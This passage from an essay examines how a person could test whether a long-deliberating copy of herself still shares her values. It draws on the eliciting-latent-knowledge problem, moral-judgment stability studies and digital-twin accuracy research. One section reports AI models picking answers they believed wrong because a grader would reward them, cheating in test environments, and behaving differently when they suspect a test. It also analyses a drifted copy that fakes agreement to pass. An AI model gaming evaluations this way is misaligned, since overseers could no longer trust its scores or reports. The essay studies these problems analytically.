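The main problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, has much the same structure. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would leave a diamond on the screen after the real one had gone, for example because somebody had tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully about scenes that people can't follow.

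Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so they get the same training scores. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* concludes that the AI would settle on one or the other for inscrutable reasons, or as if by tossing a coin. The two reporters give different answers when the video fools people, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

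If the people who label the training scenes sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. Ana's test has the same bias. Suppose she judges 100 new cases and gets four of them wrong by her own standards, as she did with the doctor and the prisoner. A faithful copy that has corrected only those four mistakes agrees with her 96 times. A copy that has drifted and is predicting her answers can agree 100 times. If she tested several copies and kept the one with the highest score, she would reject the faithful one.

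The two cases differ. The diamond is either in the vault or not, and Christiano and colleagues stress that such questions are not philosophically fraught. Somebody could open the vault and look, whereas nothing comparable would show Ana that the food was the right choice. On the other hand, training rewards the reporter for matching people's labels, but nobody has trained the copy to match Ana's verdicts. The copy started with her values, including whatever honesty she has, so she needn't suspect it of merely predicting her verdicts unless it has acquired a reason to do so.

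The parallel is closer for a delegate that exists only as a definition, because a tester must rely on an AI's prediction of its answers. If developers trained that AI on cases where people felt sure of the delegate's answer, it might have learned to report what people expect the delegate to say.

Perhaps Ana could recognise a predictor because it never surprises her. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar idea, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then describes the one it chose. Its answers vary widely, but they are still only guesses a person might make. Ana might likewise distrust a copy that had found nothing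 to correct in a thousand years, but a copy that expected this could disagree with her about a few cases on which she was already wavering.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test would meet four conditions:

1. Ana judges the cases after the builders have made the copy, and none of them is an old case with the names changed.
2. The copy doesn't see her verdicts, or anything that reveals them, before it gives its own.
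3. The copy says what it thinks is right by the values behind its ranking, and leaves aside what it expects Ana to say.
4. The copy finishes the ranking and writes down its main principles before it sees the first case, and it can't revise them afterwards.

Ana should give her verdicts soon after the scan, because her own values will go on changing. If she waits until she is seventy, a disagreement with the copy may show only that she has changed since the scan. She also has to word the cases neutrally. If she writes that a charity can feed three hundred starving people or buy yet another telescope, the copy can guess her verdict from the wording.

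The copy has to fix its conclusions before it sees the cases, because it can learn from them. After six cases about hunger, it could tell what Ana was worried about and amend its principles accordingly. Its later verdicts would then be weak evidence about the ranking, which it produced with the old principles. If the copy is a simulation, the builders can prevent this by saving its state at the end of the thousand years and putting each case to a fresh run from that state. No run remembers any other, so the copy can't adapt as the test goes on.

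Ana still has to retire cases once she has used them. Suppose she keeps rejecting a copy, having it think for another century, and testing it again on the same cases until it passes. Even if the copy never remembers the cases, she is repeating the mistake of the developers with the photographs, because she stops as soon as a version happens to fit those particular cases.

### A copy with a motive to pass

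A copy may care how the test turns out. If it has drifted and wants people to act on its ranking, it needs Ana's approval. A faithful copy could have the same motive, because it believes its ranking is right and may fear that Ana will reject all of it over a few corrections she isn't in a position to understand.

Ana can still judge new cases after the scan and keep her verdicts from the copy. But secrecy gives her little protection against a copy that is trying to match her, because it can predict her verdicts. She also can't enforce the instruction to say what it thinks is right. If the copy predicts that she will choose the food and presents this as its own judgment, it gives the same answer as a copy that sincerely prefers the food. Asking for a separate prediction doesn't expose it either, since it can give the same answer twice.

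Fixing the conclusions beforehand stops the copy from rewriting its ranking of futures to please Ana, but the copy can still keep a ranking that neglects hunger while choosing the food whenever anybody asks. Ana might notice the conflict if she understood the futures in the ranking, but she is using test cases because she doesn't understand many of them.

AI systems already show some of this behaviour. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) recounts a training episode in which the model knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it, and chose it over the answer it believed right.

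Telling the model it is being tested can also change what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

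In 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model also linked a concrete choice it made to its treating the situation as a test. However, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. If a copy knew that Ana was testing it, she could likewise suspect that the test had influenced some of its verdicts without being able to tell which.

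### What a perfect score can establish

Suppose now that the copy answers honestly and that Ana's verdicts contain no noise, so that she would give the same ones if she judged the cases again. Someone draws *n* held-out cases at random from a large collection, and the copy agrees with her about every one. Let *p* be the share of cases in the whole collection on which they would disagree. If the draws are independent, the probability of a perfect score is

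(1 − *p*)^*n*

The conventional 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Unless *n* is small, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases, with no disagreements | Upper bound on disagreement rate | 3/*n* |
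|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

After 100 agreements, Ana can treat a disagreement rate above 3 per cent as implausible, because a copy with a higher rate would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 3 per cent may not be 95 per cent, since it also depends on what she believed before the test. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, she needs 300 cases without a disagreement.

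Ana's 300 cases have to be separate. If her assistant writes 30 stories and tells each in ten slightly different ways, the copy's verdict on one version may settle its verdict on the other nine. In the worst case, she has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

If the copy might not be honest, extra cases soon stop helping. Suppose Ana thinks there is a one in five chance that a drifted copy would predict her verdicts perfectly instead of judging the cases itself. A drifted copy then has at least a one in five chance of a perfect score, however many cases she uses. If she starts at even odds of drift, and a faithful copy is certain to get a perfect score, a perfect score can lower the odds of drift to 1 to 5 at best, a probability of one in six.

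The bound also applies only to the collection the cases came from. If that collection consists of dilemmas about charities, hospitals and promises, a perfect score limits how often Ana and the copy disagree about dilemmas like those, but not how often they disagree about the futures in the ranking, many of which are unlike anything in the collection.

A copy's values can change greatly while its disagreement rate within the collection stays low. Suppose concern about hunger decides one case in 200, and the copy has stopped caring about hunger altogether, so it disagrees with Ana about all of these cases and no others. Its disagreement rate is 0.5 per cent. It would have a 61 per cent chance of agreeing with her on all of 100 random cases, and a 22 per cent chance on all of 300.

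Even a faithful copy is unlikely to get a perfect score. A single disagreement in 100 cases raises the upper bound to 4.7 per cent, and Ana could cause one herself by giving a verdict on a bad day that she wouldn't have given the day before.

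## How steady people's verdicts are and how closely stand-ins match them

Suppose Ana judges the charity case on Monday and chooses the food. On Thursday she judges it again among many other cases and chooses the telescope. She has learned nothing new about hunger or astronomy in between, and she doesn't notice that she has changed her answer. A copy that chose the food both times would agree with her on Monday and disagree on Thursday.

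*Retest agreement* is how often a person gives the same verdict when they judge the same case again. If Ana's is 85 per cent, she changes her verdict on 15 of every 100 cases, and no delegate can agree with both of her answers to those 15. A tester who doesn't know this could easily mistake her inconsistency for drift in the delegate. Psychologists often report a figure like this for their questionnaires. But *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who collect people's moral preferences for use in AI systems almost always ask each person only once.

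### How often people change their verdicts

Boerstler and colleagues build partly on earlier evidence from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), who asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six trolley-style dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Six to eight days later they asked again, with the characters' names changed. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". For the average dilemma, 14 per cent of participants crossed the midpoint, rejecting a sacrifice they had approved of or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas, and a little over half the participants crossed the midpoint at least once.

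Thinking about the dilemmas during the week probably doesn't explain most of the reversals. If it did, the new verdicts should mostly have lasted, but when 241 of the participants came back for a third session, those who had reversed a verdict were more likely to reverse it again than the others were to change theirs. Fewer than one reversal in five came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds. This is weaker evidence, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds.

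Trolley dilemmas are far-fetched, and they are about whether to act at all. Boerstler and colleagues used a choice that hospitals really face, which is who should get a kidney when two patients need one and only one is available. Participants judged 60 pairs of imaginary patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' sides swapped and their characteristics reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The results cover 19 people in the first of two studies and 52 in the second.

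People departed from their usual answer about 1 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, and roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time when the pair was controversial. Careless clicking doesn't seem to be the reason. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. The best predictor of switching was how nearly equal the two patients were under the weights the person seemed to give to waiting time, obesity and so on. The closer they were, the more likely the person was to switch.

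Some of these people may have been indifferent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose one today and the other tomorrow without changing their values. If Ana is indifferent between two options, her copy's choice between them is not evidence of drift, so it would help to let her say that a case is a tie.

These figures measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared one session with the next, so a reversal rate of 14 per cent means that people stayed on the same side, or were undecided at least once, 86 per cent of the time. The kidney studies instead counted departures from each person's most frequent answer. This makes people look steadier, because even someone who tossed a coin each time would give their most frequent answer in 66 per cent of six showings, on average.

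### Training and reflection don't remove the problem

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers, who judge such cases as part of their work, and to two comparison groups. The order influenced the verdicts of all three groups by a similar amount. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Someone who uses verdicts to choose a principle, as in reflective equilibrium, could therefore end up with a different principle depending on which case they read first.

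In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection would help. They made participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways to describe it. The delay didn't reduce the influence of order or wording, and the philosophers were no less susceptible than academics from other fields. Other researchers have since confirmed such findings, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

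Order effects can also go unnoticed when Ana is retested. If she reads the cases in the same order both times, the order can push her verdicts the same way, so her retest agreement will be high even though both sets of verdicts contain the same distortion. Retest agreement measures only how steady she is. If she had never asked herself why she put the townsman with toothache before the prisoner, she might have given that verdict every week for years. Whoever runs the test should shuffle the cases between her two sittings to reveal order effects.

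### Steady answers from a changing rule

A person's answers to a few repeated cases could stay the same while the way they decide changes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for both kinds of change in a larger kidney study. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. The sessions were usually about two days apart, and each again contained 60 pairs of patients. Eight characteristics described each patient:

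- the number of children who depended on them
- the years of life they would gain
- how much they drank before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity
- the hours they could work afterwards
- years on the waiting list
- the chance that their body would reject the kidney

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, and Keswani and colleagues designed them to differ in difficulty. In the two easiest pairs, one patient was ahead on seven of the eight characteristics and the other was ahead on one. In two others, each patient was ahead on two characteristics and they were level on the other four. In the last two, each patient was ahead on four. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they were clearly steadiest on the easiest pairs. They were less steady when the two patients were close by the standards they appeared to use, when they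 seemed to consider many characteristics, and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to decide.

To find out whether people's way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model estimates how much weight the person gives to each characteristic, adds up the weighted differences between the patients, and predicts a choice. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Two models can agree by luck, so the score corrects for chance:

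model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80 per cent of the pairs and chance alone would give 50 per cent, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Identical predictions score 1. Scores tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Finally, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

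| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier half | Steadier half | 147 |
| Steadier half | Less steady half | 49 |
| Less steady half | Steadier half | 55 |
| Less steady half | Less steady half | 153 |

The 49 people in the second row are the ones who should interest Ana, because they answered the repeated pairs relatively consistently while the models fitted to all their answers shifted. Over the sessions, they seemed to rely on fewer characteristics, giving more weight to the one that mattered most to them and less to the second most important.

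For example, suppose a man begins by caring about both years of life gained and dependent children, and ends up caring only about years of life. His choice between two patients can change only if one would gain more years, the other has more children, and he had previously chosen the one with more children. If none of the six repeated pairs is like that, his answers to them won't reveal the change. A change in Ana's copy could be hidden in the same way if her test cases never set hunger against anything the copy now prefers.

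It is less clear how much can be concluded from these 49 people. A median split puts half the participants in the less steady group however steady they are, and two people on either side of the median may hardly differ. The two measures are also imperfectly correlated, at 0.65. If both followed bell curves, that correlation alone would put about 55 people in each of the mixed groups, so the 49 need not be a distinct kind of person.

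Sixty answers are also not many from which to estimate eight weights. The earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues gives an idea of how much the fitted models vary for this reason alone. They simulated a perfectly consistent decision-maker, who in the second study always chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. The simulated decision-maker answered the same pairs as the participants, and they fitted a separate model to its answers from each session. The table gives the average agreement between models that weigh and add up the characteristics.

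| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent rule, two sessions | 90% | 89% |
| Same person, two sessions | 85% | 83% |
| Two different people | 80% | 78% |

The rule never changed, but the models fitted to it still disagreed on about 10 per cent of all possible pairs. Models fitted to real people disagreed on 15 to 17 per cent, so the fitting could account for well over half of that disagreement. The rest doesn't necessarily mean that people's values changed, because a person with fixed priorities who sometimes makes mistakes will also produce models that differ more than the rule's did.

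The table probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than they resemble strangers. The difference looks slight, but each model in the bottom row used all of a person's sessions, so it had far more answers to learn from and should have varied less. If the researchers had compared strangers on single sessions, they would probably have found less agreement.

The models fitted to single sessions are thus weak evidence that any particular person's values changed, but better evidence of a practical problem in training an AI on a person's choices. Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict individual participants' answers. In one type of network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the bottom row of their four groups than for people in the top row. For the least steady people, predictions also tended to get worse as the number of questions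 since the training data grew. If a delegate existed only as a definition, and a tester had to predict its answers from Ana's past verdicts, it would have the same weakness.

Keswani and colleagues cannot tell from the choices alone why participants came to rely on fewer characteristics. The participants may have been tired, or practice may have shown them what they cared about most. The researchers therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well. The sessions covered little more than a week, and the participants were ordinary people deciding about imaginary patients. Doctors or real patients might be steadier or less steady.

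### How noise changes the score of a faithful copy

Ana needs to know what score to expect from a copy that hasn't drifted. Call the verdict she would give most often, if she could judge a case many times afresh, her *settled view*. Suppose every case has two options, and each verdict she gives has a 10 per cent chance of departing from her settled view, independently of the others. She gives the same verdict twice if she follows her settled view both times or departs from it both times:

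0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Ana's retest agreement is therefore 82 per cent. A copy that always gives her settled view agrees with her whenever she gives it herself, which is 90 per cent of the time. So the copy matches Ana better than she matches herself, because it doesn't add slips of its own. If the copy were as unsteady as she is, their agreement would also drop to 82 per cent.

One can also work backwards from retest agreement, *r*, to the score a faithful and perfectly steady copy should get:

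expected score = (1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2

| Ana's retest agreement | Expected score of a faithful, steady copy |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 97% |

Now suppose the copy has drifted and gives the opposite of Ana's settled view on 5 per cent of cases. On those cases it agrees with her only when she slips. Its overall agreement is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

If Ana never slipped, this drift would lower the score from 100 per cent to 95. With her slips, it lowers the score from 90 to 86, a smaller drop that is harder to notice.

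Ana needs about 390 cases to tell 86 per cent agreement from 90 per cent, if she accepts a 5 per cent chance of failing a faithful copy and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the drifted one. She would expect about 39 disagreements with the faithful copy and 55 with the drifted one. If she fails any copy with 49 or more disagreements, she comes close to both targets.

Without slips, a faithful copy would always agree with her, so a single disagreement would identify the drifted copy, and 32 cases would give her an 80 per cent chance of finding one. Slips in 10 per cent of verdicts make the test about twelve times as long.

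Ana could reduce the noise by judging each case on three separate days and taking the majority verdict. The chance that the majority departs from her settled view is then

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The faithful copy's expected score rises to about 97 per cent and the drifted copy's to about 92. Roughly 120 cases are now enough. She still gives about 360 verdicts, so she saves little time, but her assistant writes only a third as many cases.

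This works only if her slips are independent. If she remembers Monday's answer, she may repeat it on Thursday to be consistent. The order or wording of the cases could also push all three verdicts the same way. In the trolley study, people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to do so again, which suggests that unsteadiness is concentrated in certain people and cases. Asking Ana again also won't produce a settled view of a case on which she is evenly torn.

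The calculation also assumes that she knows she slips 10 per cent of the time. If the rate is 12 per cent, a faithful copy scores 88 per cent, halfway between the 90 per cent she expected and the score she had taken as a sign of drift. But measuring her retest agreement to within two percentage points would take about 1,400 repeated cases. An easier safeguard might be to keep a second copy of the scan that hasn't deliberated at all, and give it the same cases. If the original Ana agrees with the fresh copy 82 per cent of the time and with the copy that has deliberated 70 per cent of the time, her slips are unlikely to explain the difference, since they affect her agreement with both copies.

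### How well today's stand-ins match people

Nobody can scan a brain and run it yet, but researchers have built cruder stand-ins and compared them with the people they represent. The most detailed comparison is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, on topics from their childhood to their politics. The participants then took surveys and played games for real money, and did both again two weeks later.

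To create a stand-in, Park and colleagues gave a language model information about one participant and told it to answer as that person would. They held back the answers the model had to predict, and removed survey questions that closely resembled the interview questions. The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and other subjects. When participants answered the survey again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 per cent of the time.

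Park and colleagues also divide each stand-in's accuracy by the participants' retest agreement. The first version of their work reported 85 per cent for stand-ins built from interviews, a figure that Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* repeats. A later analysis, also with the older model GPT-4o, lowered it to 83 per cent. The latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, and the scores are higher.

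| What the model knew | Accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Share of retest agreement, Opus 5.5 | Share of retest agreement, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 77% | 71% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 76% | 71% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 88% | 82% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 88% | 83% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 86% |

A share of 92 per cent is less close to perfect than it sounds, because a stand-in can score higher than the person's retest agreement. In the faithful copy example, the copy scores 90 per cent and Ana's retest agreement is 82 per cent, so the copy's share would be 110 per cent. The bottom of the scale is misleading too, because somebody who ignored the individual and always gave the sample's most common answer would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, about 75 per cent of the retest figure.

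A more informative measure is how much a stand-in gains from information about the particular person. The best stand-in in the table beats the most common answer by 13.5 points, compared with about 20 for the participants' own second answers. Park and colleagues also compared the stand-ins with a simulation given no information about the participant. A stand-in built from demographic facts matched this generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the person only 61 per cent. The one built from the interview and survey answers matched the person 73 per cent of the time and the generic simulation 64 per cent, so it reflected something specific to that person.

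Results were worse for the money games, which involved choices such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger, or whether to trust one. The richer stand-ins predicted these choices no better than the demographic ones, and no better than always guessing the average. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews bring out the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. This is a concern when testing whether a delegate shares someone's values, because a stand-in could match what the person says about generosity and still misjudge how much they would give. Several of the researchers have since founded or invested in companies that simulate people, though they designed the study and collected the data beforehand.

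An earlier project, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested "digital twins", language models given a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. In a previous test, the same kind of twin had matched its person's answers 88 per cent as closely as the person did when retested. Peng and colleagues invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, including attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions.

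They scored accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's, so a twin that gives 6 when the person gives 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also calculated how well the twins reproduced differences between people, using a correlation for each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins put the participants in the right order with the gaps between them in proportion, and 0 would mean that the twins were no help in predicting those differences.

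| Stand-in | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the accuracy of a model given only 14 demographic facts. They helped somewhat in telling people apart, but the correlation was only 0.20. The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did on 94 per cent of the outcomes, and they resembled the generic model more than they resembled their own humans. Part of the contrast with Park and colleagues' results may come from the newer model and the long interviews, although the twins did no better when Peng and colleagues tried several other models. The tasks also differed.

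Ana's test should include a stand-in that knows nothing about her. Suppose her copy agrees with her on 90 cases out of 100. If a typical stranger would agree with her on 88 of them, because most people would choose the food and keep the promise, the copy's score is very little evidence that it still has *her* values. The same score would be much stronger evidence if the stranger agreed with her on only 60.

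When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors commonly ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients and their chosen or legal stand-ins separately answered the same hypothetical questions. The stand-ins predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them.

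Because of results like these, Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and past decisions. The findings about digital twins are a reason to check whether the personal material improves on predictions from demographic facts alone.

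All these stand-ins, human and artificial, predict what someone would say now. None had deliberated at length about what the person ought to value, so Ana can't use their scores to estimate how far a faithful delegate would diverge from her after a thousand years of thought. She also can't assume it would keep scoring 90 per cent. If careful reflection led the copy to correct 5 per cent of her settled verdicts, it would agree with her 86 per cent of the time, the same rate as a copy that had drifted on 5 per cent of them.

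## Who is wrong when delegate and person disagree

A copy that has corrected Ana and a copy that has drifted can both score 86 per cent, so she has to decide who is wrong in each disagreement. Always favouring one side would ruin the test, because the copy could never correct her if her verdict always won, and it could never fail if it were allowed to explain away any verdict it rejected. It has had a thousand years to prepare its explanations, so it will have one ready whether or not its values have drifted.

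### Verdicts that cannot all be right

Ana can't simply insist on full agreement, because her verdicts may contradict one another. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes three things:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

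Any two of these beliefs rule out the third, so a consistent delegate can share at most two of them. In Carlsmith's example, Giovanni would give up the claim that the cases are alike if he had to choose. A faithful delegate would then presumably look for a difference between the cases, such as distance. Peter Singer, who made the drowning child famous, concludes instead that we should give the money away. A delegate that agreed with Singer would share two of Giovanni's three beliefs, and so would a delegate that let the child drown. Giovanni can choose between these delegates only if he knows which belief he would rather give up, and many people in his position wouldn't know.

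The conflicts are harder to escape in population ethics, which compares futures that contain different numbers of people. Much of Ana's ranking consists of such comparisons. Suppose that quality of life runs in small steps from 100, a splendid life, down to 3, a life barely worth living, and 2, which is slightly worse. Many people find these claims plausible:

- For any population, some larger population living one step lower is at least as good.
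- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the one is better off than everyone in the other, the better-off population is better.
- No number of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion splendid ones.

Derek Parfit called the denial of the last claim the Repugnant Conclusion. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a short proof of the Repugnant Conclusion from the other two claims. Suppose there are ten billion people at level 100, and Ana thinks that doubling the population makes up for each one-level drop. After 98 doublings, there are about 3 × 10^39 people at level 2, and this population is at least as good as the original. The same number of people at level 3 is better still. So an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than ten billion excellent ones.

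If Ana judged every comparison separately, she would give 100 verdicts: one for each of the 98 steps down, one for the move from level 2 to level 3, and one for the first population against the last. A consistent copy can agree with at most 99 of them. One copy might accept every step, and therefore the Repugnant Conclusion. Another might reject only the step from level 51 to level 50, and agree with Ana that the splendid lives are better. Both would score 99 per cent, but they would rank the first and last populations in opposite orders.

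Ana can't avoid the problem by finding a better theory. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) proves that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counterintuitive implications. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists the ways to respond to such theorems: abandon one of the conditions, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain why the theorem matters less than it seems. A delegate whose job is to rank futures can hardly choose scepticism, so it will probably have to reject something Ana finds obvious.

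The person should look for contradictions among her own verdicts before she sets a pass mark for the delegate. If her 100 verdicts contain five contradictions that share no verdicts, even a perfect delegate must disagree with her at least five times.

### Two hard cases and four rules

Any rule for settling disagreements should work in both of the following cases.

A merchant in 1800 confidently approves of slavery. He owns no slaves, has no money in the trade, and has thought about the question calmly, so his verdict meets the usual conditions for a considered judgment. His delegate reflects for a long time and condemns slavery.

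Ana's copy returns with a clever argument that extreme suffering doesn't matter. It argues that pain is bad only if it is bad for someone, and that being someone requires a mind that connects one moment with the next. The worst agony, it says, destroys that connection, so a headache is bad for the person who has it but the worst agony is bad for nobody. Ana is sure the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake.

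A good rule would let the merchant's delegate overrule him but stop the copy from overruling Ana. The table shows how four possible rules handle these two cases.

| Rule | Merchant and slavery | Ana and suffering |
|---|---|---|
| The person's verdict always wins | Fails, because nothing can correct him | Works |
| The delegate wins if it can explain the person's error | Works if his approval rests on an error | Fails, because the copy has an explanation |
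| The person judges again after hearing the delegate's reasons | Fails if he won't change his mind | Fails if the argument persuades her |
| Only the person's firmest verdicts bind the delegate | Fails, because he is sure | Works |

If the person's verdict always overrides the delegate's, the merchant's delegate had no reason to reflect. Giovanni's delegate couldn't follow this rule, because no consistent answer fits all of Giovanni's beliefs.

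The rule that the delegate wins whenever it can explain the person's error does better with the merchant. Suppose he approves of slavery partly because planters have told him that enslaved parents hardly notice when somebody sells their children. His delegate can point out that this is false. But Ana's copy can also offer an explanation, that evolution gave her a horror of agony because ancestors who dreaded injury had more children. That may well be true, but an evolutionary origin doesn't show that her verdict is mistaken, just as it doesn't show that we are mistaken to care about our relatives' survival.

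Ana could tighten the rule by accepting only explanations that name a particular false belief or distorting influence and that she can check without relying on the copy's word. This would exclude the evolutionary story about agony and allow the explanation from the merchant's delegate, which the merchant can check by talking to people whose children were sold. But the tighter rule also blocks some welcome changes. If the merchant knew all the facts and cared more about rank than freedom, his delegate would have no false belief to point to. Its condemnation of slavery might then count as drift by his standards, even though the world would be better for it.

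### Judging again after hearing the reasons

It seems fairer to let the copy explain its verdict before Ana decides, so that it has a chance to correct her. This works if good reasons change her mind and bad ones don't, but experiments give little reason to assume that.

People who have already made a moral decision seldom change it. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in a dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Reading only opposing reasons made people slightly more likely to switch than reading only supporting ones, but most kept their decision whatever they read. They also rated reasons for their own choice more favourably than reasons against it. The merchant would probably still approve of slavery after hearing his delegate's reasons.

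People who haven't yet decided can be easy to sway. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people advice about the footbridge dilemma before asking whether it was right to push the man. The advice was for or against pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share who thought pushing was right among the 1,269 people who afterwards correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was.

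| Source of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice made a difference of more than 40 percentage points in every row, and the arguments had no further effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that spares them a painful choice.

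The two experiments used different materials, so the earlier decision may not explain the contrast. If it does, recording Ana's verdicts before she hears from the copy makes her less likely to be swayed by its arguments, good or bad.

Extra thinking time also doesn't seem to help people tell strong arguments from weak ones. A 2012 experiment suggested that it does, but *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications that failed to find the effect. Czech students read about consensual sex between adult siblings, followed by a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. Some then had two minutes to reflect. In one replication, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time made a difference. In the other, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those who had time to think.

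Being asked for reasons may itself change a verdict. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) reports three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms than people who answered intuitively, regardless of how long they took. So if Ana changes her verdict after talking with the copy, the copy's reasons may not be the cause. She could check by first reconsidering some of the disputed cases on her own.

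### Telling insight from manipulation

Suppose Ana comes to accept the argument about suffering. She may have learned something, or a cleverer mind may have talked her into a mistake. Carlsmith suggests that one sign of being talked into a mistake is that the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, you have little reason to trust the belief he gave you. The advice about the footbridge looks suspect by this test, because it swayed people in either direction, even without an argument.

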